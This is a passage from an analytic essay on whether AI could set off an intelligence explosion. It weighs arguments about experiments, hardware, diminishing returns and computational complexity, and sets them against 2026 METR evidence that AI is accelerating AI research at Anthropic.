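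This describes today's leading systems rather well, since nobody can explain in detail why a large language model gives a particular answer. But developers still improve these models by changing the training data or the learning algorithm, testing the result, and keeping the changes that help. A machine that could do this job well would be enough to start the process, so Loosemore and Goertzel assumed more than they needed to.

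Bishop also doubted that the rise would be fast. By his count, an intelligent species has created another intelligence only once, and that took about 50,000 years. He summed up his view as "Development? Probably. Explosive development? Who knows?" But people had no computers for nearly all of that time, so the figure is weak evidence of how long the next step would take.

### Four answers with data behind them

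**Investment.** Little money went into general AI in 2011. Loosemore and Goertzel predicted that a convincing prototype would set off something like the Apollo programme, and they did not believe the shortage could be permanent. The money has come before human-level AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing could be the largest ever. Spending on AI hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply spending by about 9,500, so money may still become a limit later.

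**Hardware.** The available hardware limits how many copies of an expert machine people can run. If the first human-level machine needed a world-class supercomputer, people might build hundreds of such machines within a couple of years, but not a million. Loosemore and Goertzel thought this would slow only the early stages, because hardware would get cheaper. Current models need a supercomputer for training but much less hardware to run. If a model is trained on a million chips and each copy runs on 100, those million chips can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends.

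**Bandwidth.** Loosemore and Goertzel doubted that communication between machines would cause much delay, because the machines could work on separate parts of the research. They worried more about connections inside a single machine. If every item in its working memory must connect to every other, a thousand times as many items need about a million times as many connections. Language models have this problem because a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. Developers still increased the amount of text a model could process at once from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to a million in 2024, which takes about 250,000 times as many comparisons with the standard method.

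**Quantum computing.** Loosemore and Goertzel saw no evidence that thinking depends on quantum effects. They argued that if it did, people would only have to wait for quantum computers. Chalmers made a similar argument in reply to Penrose. The language models behind the mathematical results of 2026 run on ordinary chips, so at least research mathematics doesn't require a quantum computer.

### Two limits at the same point

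Loosemore and Goertzel argue that light-speed delays are unlikely to prevent a silicon version of neurons from running faster than the originals. Neurons are slow because evolution was limited to fluid-filled tubes and molecular gates. Light-speed delays would rule out a faster silicon version only if they happened to become serious at almost exactly the speed biology had reached, which would be a strange coincidence because evolution never selected between the two designs.

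Signals must cross a machine in about 1.25 microseconds for it to think 1,000 times as fast as a brain. Light travels 375 metres in that time, so the machine could be as large as a data centre.

They use the same argument about experiments. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that natural processes are too slow. If the supply of scientists limits research now, it would be a coincidence if research had also reached the limit on how fast experiments can go. With twice as many scientists, some would find faster ways to experiment.

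This version is much weaker because laboratories constantly balance scientists against equipment, whereas evolution never balanced the speed of neurons against the speed of light. A sensible director hires people until another salary would bring no more progress than spending the same money on experiments. This policy, rather than coincidence, makes both limits matter at about the same point. If scientists suddenly became a thousand times as productive, experiments would quickly become the main constraint. Loosemore and Goertzel are probably right that the scientists would then find faster methods, but the argument from coincidence doesn't show how much faster.

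### Faster hardware as the fallback

Even a machine that understood its own software might find it too complex to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel expect a machine to be better at improving its software than human programmers, partly because it could connect directly to programming tools. But they don't rely on this, because the machine could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. Similarly, they argue that if limited bandwidth prevented deeper thought, the machine could still think the same thoughts faster.

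The fallback meets one of their standards, 1,000H, because that is a rate of discovery. But it falls short by their comparison with mice, because it brings only what Hutter calls a speed explosion. Even the rate of discovery may rise less than the speed of thought, since, as Hutter points out, a faster agent doesn't get its observations any sooner.

Faster hardware is also harder to get than Loosemore and Goertzel suggest. They imagine a thousandfold increase in clock speed, but the clock speeds of ordinary processors have risen little since the mid-2000s. Chipmakers have mostly added more parallel processors instead, which helps run many copies of an AI but doesn't always make a single train of thought faster. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge that designing much faster chips would require laboratories, factories and experiments, so their answer about software depends on their answer about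 experiments.

### How much slow experiments would matter

Suppose that a share *w* of research time consists of waiting that nobody can shorten, and that the rest is thinking, which becomes *s* times as fast. Research as a whole then becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times as fast. If thinking is 1,000 times as fast and 10% of the time is waiting, research is only about 9.9 times as fast. If 1% is waiting, it is about 91 times as fast. To make discoveries even 100 times as fast, waiting must take up no more than about 0.9% of research time.

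Loosemore and Goertzel would reply that *w* isn't fixed. A cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a few tiny experiments instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. If better methods cut the waiting from 10% of the original time to 2%, research would be about 48 times as fast. They admit that some experiments may be impossible to shorten this way, and that nobody can tell in advance how many.

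AI research has a somewhat different problem. Most of its experiments run on computers, and researchers have many more ideas than they have chips to test them on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for experiments)<sup>0.45</sup>.

In this model, faster researchers can always partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. The table compares this model with the fixed waiting times, assuming that computing power for experiments stays the same.

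| Assumption | Research speed if thinking is 1,000 times as fast | Research speed if thinking is a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of research time is unavoidable waiting | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% of research time is unavoidable waiting | 91 times | 100 times |
| Labour and computing power matter equally (both exponents 0.5) | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Greenblatt's exponents | 45 times | 2,000 times |

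If some waiting is unavoidable, research has a maximum speed, however fast the thinking. In the other two cases there is no maximum, but research speeds up far less than thinking does. With thinking at 1,000 times human speed, research stays below 100 times its present pace under all four assumptions.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve at an accelerating rate. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and Moore's law continued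 only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

Thorstad argues that machines can't escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. That is true, but the machines also become better researchers as they improve, so the question is which effect is stronger. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so an 18-fold drop in productivity means each doubling took about 15% more work than the last. In Solomonoff's scenario, where each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed, progress would still accelerate. The first doubling would take two years, the second about 14 months and the third about eight months.

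Solomonoff's scenario doesn't include slow experiments. Thorstad similarly argues that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never be more than ten times as fast. Building factories and power stations would also take time. Harder ideas and slow experiments together are a more serious obstacle than harder ideas alone.

Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and some other measures. The chess example depends on the rating scale. Under the usual formula, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead 100 times as much, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in this ratio. The weather example is harder to answer because a day of accurate forecasting is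 a natural unit, and each extra day has required a large increase in computing power.

Thorstad is arguing against a rapid explosion, however. He calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. He thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, but in both examples it would still lead to superintelligence.

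### Limits from computational complexity

The computer scientists Toby Walsh and Drew McDermott have raised a related objection from complexity theory, that designing better AI might be a problem on which even much faster computers make little progress. Suppose that each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the last, but makes the machine only 10% faster. The eleventh improvement would then take almost 400 times as long as the first, and progress would soon become imperceptible.

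Nobody has shown that designing better AI is computationally intractable. Even if the general problem is intractable, an AI doing the research needs to find only one design that works better than the last. Complexity theory applies to human researchers too, and they have kept improving AI. It gives good reasons to expect that some problems will remain out of reach for any machine, but not that intelligence will stop rising near the human level.

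### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network software, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Chollet holds that civilisation creates AI, through billions of brains, books and tools accumulated over thousands of years, and that a single machine, like a single person, could not design something more intelligent than itself. Yudkowsky replies with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go is a very favourable case, because its rules can be programmed exactly and a machine can simulate millions of games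 without waiting for experiments. The example shows that one machine can outdo a civilisation's accumulated skill, but leaves open whether it can do so where information arrives slowly.

Yudkowsky uses a chess game to illustrate that a large group may not be much more capable than its best member. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes the result to the low bandwidth of human speech. Copies of a machine could share information much faster, but the example is still a reason not to assume that a thousand copies would be a thousand times as capable as one.

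Chollet also argues that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Science produces tools that help science, and successful investors have more money to invest, but he says other parts of these systems always become bottlenecks, so progress ends up linear or levels off. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around such bottlenecks. He agrees that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but blames human bureaucracy. Neither shows what would happen if machines did the research.

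Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI can be tested, though. If he is right, help with the thinking should hardly speed up AI research. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, with ordinary access to computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. This is close to the 45 times in Greenblatt's model.

### METR's evidence on AI research

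METR published two relevant reports in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in less than two years. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are therefore approaching the kind of machine that Loosemore and Goertzel assumed, at least for work with answers that are easy to check.

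The other report is about AI's effect on research itself. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They are confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration.

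The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data on public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Only the data on unreleased models make that explanation implausible.

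If METR is right about the cause, this is strong evidence against Chollet's claim. It is also the best evidence so far for Loosemore and Goertzel's answer about software complexity, because AI is helping to improve AI software without a thousandfold increase in clock speed.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report says that this included most of what METR found most informative, and that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the removal irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. He is right that outsiders can't check METR's explanation of the acceleration and have to trust its judgment, although METR had more access than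 any previous outside group and was free to share its main conclusions.

Naam also objects to the measurements of task length, comparing an extrapolation from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolation implies that in September 2026, the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this length is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

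The internal figures are lower partly because real work is messier than a benchmark, and perhaps because some of the tasks people try are impossible for anyone. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the models are much further from replacing researchers than the benchmarks imply. This is consistent with METR's estimate of faster progress, because a researcher can save a lot of time by handing over hundreds of short tasks and checking the results.

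### Whether computing power limits AI-run research

How much help would researchers need to double the pace of progress? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough estimate:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
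2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits well. But people are poor judges of this. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a more objective measure, the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the code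 is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

Tadepalli thinks the focus on labour misses that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

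Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings are evidence against the extreme view that more research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. They are not a test of the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs.

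Even Davidson's conclusion about the extreme view depends on Tadepalli's question. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which isn't the same as computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew faster, the past year wasn't a clean test of what labour can do by itself. METR saw no significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

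The strength of the feedback is also in dispute. In September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it was to sustain itself. On a simple reading, this means that a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 1% or 2%, then to smaller and smaller gains, for a total of 11% to 12.5%. Davidson now thinks the feedback is stronger than he used to, but that it could still be too weak to keep accelerating progress without more computing power.

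All this evidence concerns experiments on computers. We can infer very little from it about whether AI could speed up building chip factories or testing new materials, so there is still almost no data to support Loosemore and Goertzel's answer about physical experiments. But such bottlenecks limit how fast intelligence rises, and not necessarily how far. If they held AI research to five times its present pace, the machines would still make a century's worth of progress, at today's pace, in 20 years.
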